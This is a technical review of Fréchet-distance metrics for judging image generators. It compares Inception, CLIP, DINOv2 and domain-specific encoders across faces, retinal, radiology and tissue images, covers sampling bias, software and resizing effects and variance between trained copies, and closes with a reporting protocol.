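In *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022) compared Inception with CLIP on pictures of wild animals. For each network, they fitted a Gaussian to the features of real pictures, then used it to find the least probable of 10,000 generated ones. Many of the least probable pictures under CLIP's features looked wrong, while most of those under Inception's looked like ordinary animals.

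They also tested how closely each encoder's features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, by projecting them onto 1,000 random directions and averaging the p-values of a standard normality test. A very small average means the features are clearly not Gaussian.

| Collection | CLIP | Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wild animals (AFHQ) | 0.016 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹² |
| Dogs (AFHQ) | 0.19 | 1 × 10⁻³¹ |
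| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 0.067 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| ImageNet | 0.093 | 6 × 10⁻⁵⁹ |

Betzalel and colleagues recommend replacing Inception with CLIP in FID, especially outside ImageNet. But their results do not link Inception's weakness to unfamiliar subjects. Its features departed more clearly from a normal distribution on ImageNet itself than on faces, although the p-values also depend on the number of pictures. ImageNet also has classes for many wild animals, so a missing subject cannot explain the odd choice of outliers. CLIP's advantage on this test is also less certain, because Jayasumana and colleagues later rejected a normal distribution for CLIP features too.

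Betzalel and colleagues built a set of 100,000 artificial pictures with known probabilities, which let them estimate how far certain generators were from the true distribution. FID's ranking of those generators correlated at 0.70 with the ranking from one such estimate. The set could have allowed a better test of the encoders, but their main comparison did not include a score on CLIP features, so it does not show which encoder ranks generators better.

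### Changing one attribute of a face at a time

Real portraits make it hard to isolate what an encoder responds to, because attributes such as hair length and make-up tend to occur together. To avoid this problem, Kabra and Balakrishnan (2024), in *F?D*, started with 1,427 generated faces that all had light skin and short hair, with no hat, glasses, make-up, facial hair or frown. They then made copies, each edited to change, as nearly as possible, only one of eight attributes.

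They used these pairs to build two sets of faces that differed only in how many had the attribute. If 20% of one set and 50% of the other wear hats, the difference is 30 percentage points. They raised this difference from 0 to 100 points and computed the Fréchet distance under six encoders, repeating each step with ten random draws of 1,000 pairs.

The formula shows what to expect. Let $v$ be the average change in the features when a face gains the attribute, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two shares. The means then differ by $\Delta v$, and the first term of the Fréchet distance is

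$$\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2=\Delta^2\lVert v\rVert^2$$

A difference of 10 points therefore adds only 1% as much to this term as a difference of 100 points. The covariance term also changes, because a set is less varied when nearly all of its faces have the attribute or nearly all lack it. Kabra and Balakrishnan warn that a single distance may not show whether the average or the spread has changed.

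In a second experiment, they heavily blurred one region at a time in real FFHQ portraits and compared the result with the originals.

| Encoder | Training | Response to attributes | Response to blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | ImageNet labels | Mostly hats | Misses the eyes |
| SwAV | ImageNet without labels | Mostly hats | Misses eyes, nose and mouth |
| SwAV on faces | FFHQ without labels | Skin tone, skin texture, accessories | Misses eyes, nose and mouth |
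| FairFace | Labels for race, age and gender | The same, plus hair length | Misses eyes, nose and mouth |
| ArcFace | Recognising individuals | Skin tone, skin texture, accessories | Responds to eyes, nose and mouth |
| CLIP | Pictures with captions | All eight attributes | All regions |

The two versions of SwAV are the most informative pair because they share a design and a training method. The change of emphasis from hats to skin tone must therefore come mainly from the training pictures. So an encoder can pick up ImageNet's biases without being trained on its labels, which fits SwAV's poor performance elsewhere.

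However, training on faces did not make encoders sensitive to every part of a face. FairFace and the face-trained SwAV both failed to detect blurred eyes, which most people would notice at once. Kabra and Balakrishnan suggest that each encoder keeps the information its training task requires. For example, hair length is useful for predicting perceived gender, but not for recognising the same person after a haircut.

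These blind spots can affect groups of people as well as the ranking of generators. FID hardly responded to wrinkles or chubbier faces, so a generator could underrepresent older or heavier people with little effect on its score. The evidence on skin tone is less direct. The face-trained encoders responded to it strongly and the ImageNet encoders put more weight on hats, but this does not show that FID ignores skin tone.

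Even with a more sensitive encoder, any such score would compare the generated faces with a reference set, so a generator would score best by reproducing whatever imbalance that set has.

Kabra and Balakrishnan recommend encoders like CLIP over those trained on ImageNet. Part of CLIP's advantage may come from the editing, because they made some of the changes with StyleCLIP, which uses CLIP to guide its edits. CLIP also did well in the blur experiment, which avoids this problem. They did not test DINOv2. All the starting faces had light skin, so the study cannot show whether an encoder detects a hat or wrinkles equally well on darker skin.

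### Encoders trained on medical scans

An encoder trained on medical scans may not be the best choice for evaluating a generator of them. *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Woodland and colleagues in which pretraining on RadImageNet, a large collection of radiology images, gave a poorer correlation with human judgments of realism than pretraining on ImageNet.

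In *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss*, Marshall, Xu and colleagues (2026) tuned generators of liver and brain scans using the Fréchet distance as a training target, as in FD-loss, on the features of several encoders. They then trained a second network on data that included the generated scans and measured how well it outlined tumours in scans of real patients.

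The table gives the overlap between the predicted and true tumour areas, where 100% is a perfect match. The brain column covers the part of the tumour that looks bright after a contrast injection. The medical version of DINO is MedDINOv3 for the liver scans and MM-DINOv2 for the brain scans.

| Features used for tuning | Liver CT, LiTS | Liver CT, MCT-LTDiag | Brain MRI, BraTS |
|---|---|---|---|
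| No tuning | 46.9% | 60.9% | 65.0% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 44.5% | 55.8% | 65.3% |
| Inception-V3, radiology | 47.2% | 52.4% | 63.3% |
| BiomedCLIP | 47.7% | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Medical DINO | 52.3% | 64.5% | 65.5% |

The two versions of Inception-V3 have the same architecture and were trained on datasets of similar size, 1.2 million photographs and 1.35 million scans. The version trained on scans did better on one liver dataset and worse on the other two datasets. Medical models related to CLIP and DINOv2 gave the best results, which suggests that the training method matters at least as much as the subject of the training images.

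Marshall and colleagues did not test the ordinary versions of CLIP or DINOv2, so the table does not show how much the medical training contributed. Features that work well as a training target may also work poorly for evaluation. However, Marshall and colleagues cite earlier findings that distances on radiology-trained Inception features track how accurately networks segment translated scans (scans converted from one type to another).

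### Retinal pictures for training a classifier

Medical researchers often generate pictures to enlarge a small training set, so the pictures are useful if they improve a diagnostic network trained on them. Wu and colleagues measured this directly. In their main experiment, a network learned to recognise glaucoma in photographs of the retina. The training set had 2,616 pictures showing glaucoma that needed referral and 78,537 without it. They added 75,921 generated pictures of glaucoma that needed referral, enough to balance the two groups.

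The pictures came from ten snapshots of one StyleGAN3 training run and from a diffusion model at seven settings for the number of steps. A third generator, also at seven settings, made cross-sectional scans for a task in which a network outlines layers of the retina. Wu and colleagues scored all 24 variants with seven measures:

- the Fréchet distance on Inception features, in its usual form and with more careful resizing
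- the Fréchet distance on CLIP features and on those of RETFound, a network trained on retinal pictures
- KID and CMMD
- feature likelihood divergence on DINOv2 features

To compare rankings they used Kendall's τ. If two rankings of $n$ variants agree on the order of $C$ pairs and disagree on $D$, then

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Lower scores are supposed to be better, while higher accuracy is better, so the ideal result here is −1.

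For the StyleGAN3 snapshots, τ was 0.69 with six of the measures and 0.64 with RETFound. Ten snapshots make 45 pairs, and a τ of 0.69 means that in about 38 of them, the snapshot with the worse score produced the better classifier. For the two diffusion models, the correlations ranged from −0.05 to −0.43, and none was statistically significant.

Unfamiliarity with retinas cannot explain these results, because the retinal encoder did almost exactly as badly as Inception. The measures also agreed closely, with τ above 0.5 in 62 of 63 comparisons, perhaps because the snapshots differed so much. Their FIDs ranged from 194 to 6, and almost any encoder can rank pictures that different. The experiment is therefore a weak test of which encoder is best.

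It does show that generated pictures can resemble real ones more closely without being more useful for training. Wu and colleagues suggest that the later snapshots may have produced less variety, too few difficult cases or pictures that did not quite match their labels. The same mismatch occurs with familiar subjects. Borji describes experiments in which Ravuri and Vinyals trained classifiers only on generated pictures and tested them on real ones. FID did not predict the classifiers' accuracy either, and with the best GAN, accuracy was 27.9% lower than with training on real pictures.

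### Calibrating encoders for tissue samples

Pathologists examine thin slices of stained tissue, which computers store as many small square pictures called tiles. Researchers in this field already tend to replace Inception with specialist encoders. *HistoFID* (Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) compared Inception-V3 with five of these encoders, mainly on about 500,000 tiles from 2,119 breast-tissue slides.

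They first measured the distance between two halves of the same real collection, with 25,000 tiles in each. This distance, which serves as the encoder's floor, ranged from 5.9 to 175.2 across encoders. They then divided each encoder's other distances by its floor, much as FDr divides by the distance for held-out photographs. The table gives these ratios for real tiles from a public archive and for tiles from two generators, PixCell and CytoSyn.

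| Encoder | Floor | Public archive | PixCell | CytoSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 8.5 | 16.3 | 1.96 | 2.14 |
| Phikon-v2 | 5.9 | 16.6 | 2.97 | 2.89 |
| CONCH | 14.7 | 17.4 | 2.52 | 1.42 |
| UNI2-h | 35.9 | 7.8 | 1.76 | 1.52 |
| Virchow2 | 175.2 | 7.6 | 1.65 | 1.49 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 123.7 | 7.3 | 1.59 | 1.44 |

Dividing by the floor cut the variation between encoders by 89% within the collection and by 58% for the public archive. The 89% cut is expected, since two random samples from one collection should give a ratio near 1 with any encoder. Dividing cannot change which generator scores better with a given encoder, because both scores are divided by the same number.

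The ratios also depend on the number of tiles. If the two halves follow the same distribution, the floor is only sampling error, roughly $c/N$ for $N$ tiles, and the ratio is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{FD}_\infty+c/N}{c/N}=1+\frac{N\,\mathrm{FD}_\infty}{c}$$

Doubling the number of tiles would turn a ratio of 2 into about 3, so only ratios from equally large samples are comparable.

Bhat and colleagues divide the encoders into a group sensitive to where the tiles came from, the first three in the table, and a less sensitive group. CytoSyn scores as more realistic than PixCell with all five specialist encoders, including Phikon-v2 and CONCH from the sensitive group. PixCell scores better only with Inception-V3, and by a small margin. These results do not support the paper's argument that the division also decides which generator looks more realistic.

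So the real disagreement is between one encoder trained on ordinary photographs and five trained on tissue. We would expect this if ImageNet features suit tissue images poorly, but no pathologist judged the generated tiles, so the five tissue encoders could all be wrong in the same way. The two generators also had different tasks, because PixCell was given the features of real tiles and CytoSyn was not.

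Two pathologists ranked real tiles altered by changes in staining, loss of focus or file compression according to how similar they looked to the original. Inception's distances had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the pathologists' order, almost the same as the 0.96 for Phikon-v2 and Virchow2, so specialist training brought almost no advantage for visible damage of this kind. The study's lead group works for a company whose compression software was among the methods tested.

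Specialist encoders were not always better than Inception at ignoring irrelevant changes to an image. Tissue on a slide has no natural upright position, yet rotating a tile by 90 degrees changed the features of UNI2-h and Phikon-v2 more than it changed Inception's. The cosine similarity between the features before and after rotation was 0.73 for UNI2-h, 0.72 for Phikon-v2, 0.85 for Inception and 0.98 for CONCH.

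### A score without a pretrained network

If every encoder carries over the priorities of its training, one option is to use no trained encoder at all. *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (2023) proposes a score based on wavelets, which separate coarse from fine detail by fixed arithmetic. The simplest kind replaces two neighbouring pixel values $a$ and $b$ with

$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}$$

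The first number measures overall brightness and the second measures local change. Repeating the step describes the picture at several scales. The score then compares real and generated pictures using these numbers instead of a network's features.

The paper compares two generators, StyleSwin and a diffusion model called DDPM, and describes StyleSwin's pictures as better on both faces and churches. DDPM had the better FID on the CelebA-HQ faces, but StyleSwin had the better wavelet score on both collections.

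The test was small, covering only two generators and two collections. Wavelets also don't represent objects, so a face with a misplaced eye could have a normal amount of detail at every scale. The score seems most useful for checking whether a result depends on what a particular network learned.

### When distance from ImageNet predicts failure

The same comparison helps explain why FID failed on the faces. Inception assigned DDPM's faces to its 1,000 classes in proportions closer to those of the real portraits, although the classes fit portraits badly. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had shown that matching such proportions lowers FID without visibly improving the pictures. On the churches, which have an ImageNet class, the proportions were similar for both generators and StyleSwin had the better FID.

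Subjects unlike ImageNet are therefore risky mainly when the generators differ in how well they match these accidental classes. Comparing the class proportions first, as *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* does, shows this risk more directly than judging how far a collection is from ImageNet.

How much a dataset differs from ImageNet is, alone, a poor guide to whether FID will rank generators correctly. When Stein and colleagues compared FID with human ratings, it did no worse on faces than on ImageNet, the dataset Inception-V3 was trained on.

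Distance from ImageNet is a better guide to which details a score will miss. Inception missed blurred eyes and wrinkles, which matter little for telling ImageNet's classes apart, but it tracked blur and staining in tissue about as well as the specialists did. A specialist encoder needs the same kind of test before anyone relies on it, because FairFace was trained on faces and still missed the blurred eyes.

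## Choosing, running and reporting a score with CLIP or DINOv2

An FD-DINOv2 score depends on the encoder's exact weights, the number of images, the resizing method and the reference set. Some of these choices change a score by more than the difference between published generators' scores, so getting the same score at two laboratories doesn't show that two generators are equally good.

### What the encoders learned from

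Part of the case for CLIP and DINOv2 is that they depend less on ImageNet than Inception-V3 does, but neither is free of it.

Oquab and colleagues built DINOv2's training data around existing collections, of which ImageNet was by far the largest. They searched about 1.2 billion web pictures for ones that resembled pictures in those collections, using the features of a network trained on ImageNet without labels. By their paper's counts, the final 142 million pictures include about 14 million from the full, roughly 22,000-class version of ImageNet and about 98 million web pictures retrieved for their resemblance to an ImageNet picture. Together these make up nearly four fifths of the data. DINOv2 was trained without ImageNet's labels, but the range of subjects in ImageNet largely determined which pictures were in its training data.

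*Fréchet Wavelet Distance* points out that Meta has not released DINOv2's training data, which makes any bias towards particular subjects hard to investigate. In that paper's tests on images unlike those in ImageNet, FD-DINOv2 only partly fixed the problem and still ranked the generators inconsistently on one dataset.

CLIP's connection to ImageNet is looser. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million captioned pictures by searching the web for 500,000 terms. Most were common words and Wikipedia article titles, but the list also included the entries of WordNet, the database of English words that supplied ImageNet's classes. The later CLIP in the 2023 human-rating study has a closer connection, because the makers of its training set, DataComp-1B, selected web pictures partly by how similar their features were to those of ImageNet photographs.

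Where an encoder had several versions, Stein and colleagues also used ImageNet to choose the weights. They took the training data and settings whose features gave a linear classifier the highest accuracy on ImageNet. This choice is in tension with their own warning that a good classifier may rely too heavily on objects to be suitable for evaluating generated pictures.

DINOv2's links to ImageNet do not give it the same problem as Inception. DINOv2 trains without labels, and the resampling results for SwAV and ResNet-50 suggest that ImageNet's labels do more harm than its images. The links matter more for subjects that ImageNet lacks, where DINOv2 may not be neutral.

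### One name, several encoders

Studies use the name "CLIP" for quite different networks. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which measures the sampling error of each encoder's score, uses yet another version.

| Study | Encoder called CLIP |
|---|---|
| Kynkäänniemi and colleagues | ViT-B/32, original weights |
| Betzalel and colleagues | ViT-B/32 |
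| Stein and colleagues | ViT-L/14 from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation, trained on DataComp-1B |
| Jayasumana and colleagues | ViT-L/14, original weights, for pictures 336 pixels wide |
| Chen and colleagues | ViT-L/14 with 768 features |

Evidence about one of these versions may not apply to another. FD-CLIP barely changed when Kynkäänniemi and colleagues resampled portraits to lower FID, but they used ViT-B/32, the version that later agreed less well with human ratings of ImageNet generators.

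DINOv2 comes in small, base, large and giant sizes, each available with or without registers. Registers are extra tokens that hold information about the whole image. Without them, a vision transformer tends to store this information in a few background patches, whose features become abnormally large.

*GPIC* (Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues, 2026) tested all eight versions of DINOv2. The paper proposes GPIC, a collection of about 100 million openly licensed, captioned pictures, as a successor to ImageNet for comparing generators. At the small, base and large sizes, the versions with registers always gave a lower FD-DINOv2 than those without, because their feature values covered a much narrower range. At the giant size, the two versions gave similar scores.

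The eight DINOv2 versions ranked the generators somewhat differently, so they differed by more than a harmless change of scale. Across the versions, scores for five generators and ImageNet's validation photographs had an average correlation of 0.847. Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.795 for the five generators. Chandrasegaran and colleagues call this strong agreement. It corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.77 between two versions, roughly what results from swapping two separate pairs of neighbours in a list of five. Someone who chose the DINOv2 version after seeing the scores could therefore sometimes determine which generator ranked first.

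They chose the large version without registers, ViT-L/14, because earlier work had used it. This is a sensible default, since the human-rating evidence for FD-DINOv2 also comes from this version. Nobody seems to have tested the versions with registers against human ratings.

### Too few pictures make every generator look worse

A Fréchet distance from a limited sample is too high on average, because errors in the estimated means and covariances add to it. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues scored the same two StyleGAN2 generators with different numbers of pictures:

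| Pictures in each set | FID on portraits | FID on cats |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 11.65 | 17.38 |
| 10,000 | 8.31 | 12.42 |
| 50,000 | 5.30 | 8.25 |
| 50,000 generated, all real pictures | 5.14 | 7.83 |

The portrait score more than halves even though the generator is the same. Repeating the evaluation does not reveal the problem. Over ten repeats with different random seeds, the portrait score typically varied by only 0.04 to 0.06, so all ten results at 5,000 pictures were wrong by nearly the same amount.

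Since the error is roughly $c/n$ for $n$ pictures, scores at two sample sizes are enough for a simple correction:

$$2\left(\mathrm{FD}+\frac{c}{2n}\right)-\left(\mathrm{FD}+\frac{c}{n}\right)=\mathrm{FD}$$

For the portraits, the scores at 5,000 and 10,000 pictures give $2\times8.31-11.65=4.97$, which is much closer to the result with 50,000 pictures than either score alone. Chong and Forsyth (2020) introduced FID∞, which extrapolates more carefully by using many sample sizes.

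Chen and colleagues measured the remaining error for Inception, DINOv2 and CLIP on seven versions of ImageNet generators. They treated a corrected estimate from 300,000 generated images as the true distance, then checked how far the usual uncorrected estimate from 50,000 images was from it.

| Encoder | Features | Average error at 50,000 | Spread of the error across generators | Range of corrected scores |
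|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 2,048 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.33 to 1.96 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 1,024 | 6.94 | 0.24 | 39.9 to 211.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 768 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 3.3 to 30.3 |

DINOv2 has the largest absolute error, but its scores are also much larger. Its error is between 3% and 17% of the corrected score, compared with 1% to 7% for CLIP and 32% to 189% for Inception. One of the seven generators has a published FID of 0.97 and a corrected FID of 0.33, so about two thirds of the published figure is sampling error.

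Fewer features help because there is less covariance to estimate. Chen and colleagues prove that for Gaussian features the error can grow with the square of the number of features. They also prove that every method needs more pictures as that number rises.

The fourth column matters more than the third for ranking generators, because only differences in the error between generators can change the order. Chong and Forsyth showed that the error depends on the generator and can reverse a ranking. Bińkowski and colleagues had earlier constructed an artificial case in which estimates from 50,000 samples consistently put two distributions in the wrong order. Among these seven generators, however, the error varied so little that it could only reorder those whose scores differed by less than about 0.1 in FID or 1 in FD-DINOv2.

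Scores are less accurate with smaller samples. With 10,000 pictures, the average error in FD-DINOv2 was 40.6, as large as the best generator's corrected score, and the error's spread across generators rose from 0.24 to 1.05. Comparing scores from different numbers of pictures is the worst practice, because a generator scored with 50,000 pictures would have an advantage of about 34 points over one scored with 10,000.

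In a test on DiT, Stein and colleagues also found that FD-DINOv2 needed only 20,000 images to come as close, proportionally, to its 100,000-image score as FID did with 50,000. They still used 50,000 images for consistency with FID.

Corrections can be worth using, but the best one depends on the sample size. With 50,000 pictures, a method by Chen and colleagues that extends FID∞ to a second correction term reduced the error in FD-DINOv2 from 6.94 to 1.26. Their most sophisticated estimator did almost as well on DINOv2 and best of all on Inception. But with 10,000 pictures, that estimator's error was 20.6 on DINOv2 and over 100 on Inception, where it was far worse than making no correction. A simple extrapolation with one correction term had an error of 2.3 on DINOv2 at that size.

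### Software and resizing

Even with the same pictures, FID depends on which copy of Inception-V3 the software loads. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues scored their portraits with copies for two machine-learning libraries, and got 5.30 with TensorFlow and 3.69 with PyTorch. For the cats, they got 8.25 and 6.64. The difference is 1.61 in both cases, about as large as the difference between many published generators. Two generators scored with the same copy might still rank correctly, but comparing a PyTorch score with a TensorFlow score from another paper would unfairly favor the generator scored with PyTorch.

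The resizing method is another hidden setting. Shrinking a picture properly requires averaging neighbouring pixels. A cruder method skips some of them, leaving jagged edges known as aliasing. *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Parmar and colleagues in which aliasing and JPEG compression shifted FID by as much as the gains that papers present as a new state of the art.

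Careful resizing methods can also produce different scores. When Stein and colleagues shrank the FFHQ portraits with a Lanczos filter, a version of StyleGAN2 scored 5.30, whereas its developers had published 4.30. The two groups traced the whole difference to the developers' use of a box filter, which takes a plain average of neighbouring pixels. The generator was trained on portraits shrunk that way, so its output probably matched a box-filtered reference set better. On ImageNet, switching between Lanczos and bicubic filtering made little difference.

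Naming the filter may not be enough either. Chandrasegaran and colleagues note that popular Python libraries implement bicubic resizing differently, so their instructions specify the library, Pillow, as well as the filter.

Little is known about how much resizing and software affect FD-DINOv2. *Align & Invert* found DINOv2's features to be stable, which suggests a smaller effect than on Inception. But a small change to every picture in a set shifts the mean, and the Fréchet distance is sensitive to that shift. Until someone measures the effect, FD-DINOv2 needs the same precautions.

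### Training the same generator twice

A published score usually comes from one trained copy of a generator. Another copy of the same design, trained on the same pictures, would score differently because the starting weights, the order of the pictures and the noise added at each training step are random.

Dufour and colleagues trained a diffusion transformer, SiT-B/2, on ImageNet 25 times with different random seeds and generated ten sets of 50,000 images from each trained model. FID ranged from 33.59 to 35.69 across the 250 sets.

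| Score | Average | Spread between trained copies | Spread between sets from one copy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 34.74 | 0.438 (1.26%) | 0.137 | 3.2 |
| FD-DINOv2 | 708.6 | 6.106 (0.86%) | 1.268 | 4.8 |

Papers sometimes report error bars from generating new pictures with one trained copy of a model. These miss most of the uncertainty, which comes from differences between trained copies. They miss an even larger share for FD-DINOv2 than for FID, although FD-DINOv2 has the smaller overall standard deviation relative to its average. Even with longer training and larger models, the standard deviation of FID between copies stayed at roughly 1% to 2% of the score.

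Dufour and colleagues advise treating any FID gap below about 2% as inconclusive. That is lenient when each of two generators has been trained only once, because both scores are uncertain. If $s$ is the spread between copies as a percentage of the score, a gap has to exceed about

$$1.96\times\sqrt{2}\times s$$

to be unlikely to arise by chance. This gives about 3.6% for FID, with $s=1.3\%$, and 2.4% for FD-DINOv2. By that standard, the FD-DINOv2 scores of 111 and 112 that two diffusion models received in the 2023 comparison are a tie. The thresholds are only a guide for other generators, since they come from one family of diffusion transformers on one dataset.

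The experiment also showed, less expectedly, that Inception and DINOv2 gave almost identical rankings of the 25 copies, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between the copies' average scores. The two encoders give very different rankings for GANs and diffusion models, though. This supports the advice of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues that FID is dependable for comparing models of the same design but risky across different designs.

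Recall has the opposite problem, because each new set of generated pictures moves all the spheres used to compute it. Its spread between sets from one trained copy of the generator was more than three times its spread between copies, so generating several sets is more informative here than retraining.

### Cost and comparability

Computing the distance takes little time. For 30,000 pictures, Jayasumana and colleagues measured about 7 seconds for the Fréchet distance and 0.07 seconds for MMD, excluding feature extraction. The Fréchet distance takes longer because its formula includes a matrix square root.

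Newer hardware and software have made the speed of computing the Fréchet distance unimportant for most purposes. On a recent Nvidia chip, Chen and colleagues computed it for 50,000 pictures in 0.026 seconds with DINOv2 features and 0.019 seconds with CLIP features. Even their slowest correction took less than two seconds. Speed could still matter to someone who computes the distance thousands of times, for instance during training.

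Extracting features takes more compute with DINOv2 ViT-L/14 than with Inception-V3, because it has about 300 million weights and Inception-V3 has about 24 million. *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* reports that its own score, which uses no network, is over 36 times faster to compute than FD-DINOv2. But a diffusion model runs a large network many times to make each picture, so generating 50,000 pictures usually takes far longer than scoring them.

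The larger drawback of switching is that new scores can't be compared with a decade of published FIDs. Nobody can convert an FID into an FD-DINOv2, so comparing a new generator with an old one means running the old one again or finding pictures it generated. When Chandrasegaran and colleagues compared FID and FD-DINOv2 for recent ImageNet generators, they had to leave SiD2 out of the FD-DINOv2 comparison because neither its weights nor its pictures were available. Stein and colleagues reduced the problem for older generators by releasing the pictures from all 41 in their study.

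### Tuning by one score and reporting another

Developers choose many settings by trying several values and keeping the one with the best score. Guidance strength is often the most influential of these settings. If FID and FD-DINOv2 favour different amounts of guidance, a generator tuned on one score is at a disadvantage on the other.

In 2024, Karras and colleagues published separate settings for their EDM2 diffusion models, one for minimising FID and another for minimising FD-DINOv2. For the largest model, the best guidance strength was 1.2 by FID and 1.7 by FD-DINOv2, where 1 means no guidance.

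Results on GPIC are consistent with this. Chandrasegaran and colleagues trained a text-to-image generator and tested three guidance strengths. FD-DINOv2 was 204.0 at a strength of 1.75, 87.8 at 4 and 76.3 at 6.25. The best strength was the highest they tried, so the optimum could be higher still. They note that 6.25 is well above the values commonly used on ImageNet with FID. This is weaker evidence than the EDM2 settings because the dataset, captions and generator all differ from the usual ImageNet tests.

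FD-DINOv2 does not favour unlimited guidance, since the strongly guided DiT had a worse FD-DINOv2 than the ordinary version in the 2023 comparison.

For nearly every generator, Stein and colleagues used the checkpoint and settings with the lowest published FID. Their FD-DINOv2 scores therefore describe generators that others had tuned for FID. The best settings for FD-DINOv2 can differ, so some of the diffusion models might have scored better with stronger guidance.

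Tuning guidance can also change which trained copy looks best. Dufour and colleagues searched for the guidance with the best FID separately for each copy and set of pictures, which took about 14 evaluations per search. The rankings of the 25 copies with tuned guidance and without guidance had a correlation of only 0.73, and eight copies moved by at least five places. Tuning roughly halved the relative spread in FID between copies, from 1.26% to 0.67%. The spread in FD-DINOv2 rose from 0.86% to 0.94%, perhaps because the search minimised FID instead.

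### What papers report in 2026

Dufour and colleagues say that most papers still give a single FID from one trained copy of the model and one set of images. Sample sizes can vary even within a paper. *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026) uses 50,000 images for some comparisons, 25,000 for others and 10,000 for a large grid of settings.

That paper checks the effect of sample size across eight matched settings. FID was 0.66 higher on average with 25,000 pictures than with 50,000, and the ranking was identical. This increase fits the $1/n$ rule, under which halving the sample should add about as much error as the full sample already had, which Chen and colleagues put at 0.63. Scores can therefore probably be compared within each table, but they need a correction before being compared between tables.

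Other papers have added newer scores next to FID, such as FD-DINOv2, CMMD or an average over six encoders, but GPIC makes FD-DINOv2 its main score. Chandrasegaran and colleagues specify 50,000 pictures made from fixed captions and compare them with a million held-out real pictures. Most ImageNet evaluations instead compare with the training set, which can reward copying training pictures.

They also publish scores for real pictures. A random 50,000 of the million test pictures has an FD-DINOv2 of 7.44 against the full million, nearly all of it from the covariance term. A separate set of 200,000 real pictures scores 2.37, so most of the 7.44 is sampling error. The 7.44 is close to the 6.94 that Chen and colleagues found for generated pictures by a different method. A score of 0 is not a realistic target on this benchmark, and a generator that scored 8 would be nearly indistinguishable from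 real pictures by FD-DINOv2.

GPIC's rules strongly discourage training a generator on DINOv2 features and require developers to disclose it if they do. One reason is that the generator would then be scored on the same features it was trained on. Another is that DINOv2 may have been trained on some of GPIC's test pictures, which nobody outside Meta can check.

### A protocol

The following steps for comparing two or more generators combine the precautions that these results call for, which no single paper sets out in full.

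1. Find out which encoders and outside data each generator used in training, then choose a main encoder that none of them used. DINOv2 ViT-L/14 without registers is the best default because it has the most support from human ratings. If a generator learned from DINOv2 or a close relative, use a large CLIP model as the main encoder instead.

2. Fix the encoder, the distance and the settings before looking at any scores. Publish the exact weights, the layer that supplies the features, the software version and the resizing library and filter.

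3. Generate 50,000 pictures from every generator. If that costs too much, use the same smaller number for all of them and report an extrapolated score beside the ordinary one. Bhat and colleagues follow the same principle with tissue images by matching the sample size of each comparison to that of its real-picture baseline.

4. Compare against real pictures that no generator trained on, if enough are available. ImageNet's validation set has only 50,000 pictures, so the usual solution there is to keep the training set as the reference and use the validation pictures as a baseline. Crop and resize the real pictures exactly as for the generators' training data, or state the difference.

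5. Score a set of held-out real pictures of the same size in the same way. This baseline shows how much of a score is sampling error. A generator that beats it has probably exploited something in the encoder or copied the reference set, and needs closer inspection.

6. Repeat the comparison with a second encoder whose training differs from the first in both task and data, such as CLIP after DINOv2. Another size of DINOv2 would share too many of the same blind spots. Include FID for comparison with older work, but don't let it decide between generators of different kinds.

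7. Tune every generator with the same score and the same number of trials, and report which score it was. If the paper reports both FID and FD-DINOv2, give the guidance strength behind each.

8. Train several copies of each generator where the budget allows. With one copy each, treat gaps below about 4% in FID, or 2% to 3% in FD-DINOv2, as ties. Several sets of pictures from one copy are much cheaper but cover only a small part of the uncertainty.

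9. Release the generated pictures, so that others can score them with encoders that don't exist yet.

10. Ask people when the encoders disagree about the order, or when the claim is that pictures look more realistic. A disagreement may also come from variety, which ratings of single pictures cannot settle, so check variety within each class separately.

Human ratings are inexpensive, though rarely collected. Stein and colleagues paid each participant £1.80 plus a tenth of a penny per correct answer, so 25 participants cost about £50 per generator before any platform fees. Most groups averaged four to seven minutes for the 200 test pictures. With 25 participants, the human error rate for an ImageNet generator had a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a difference of four or five points between two generators. Smaller differences need more participants.
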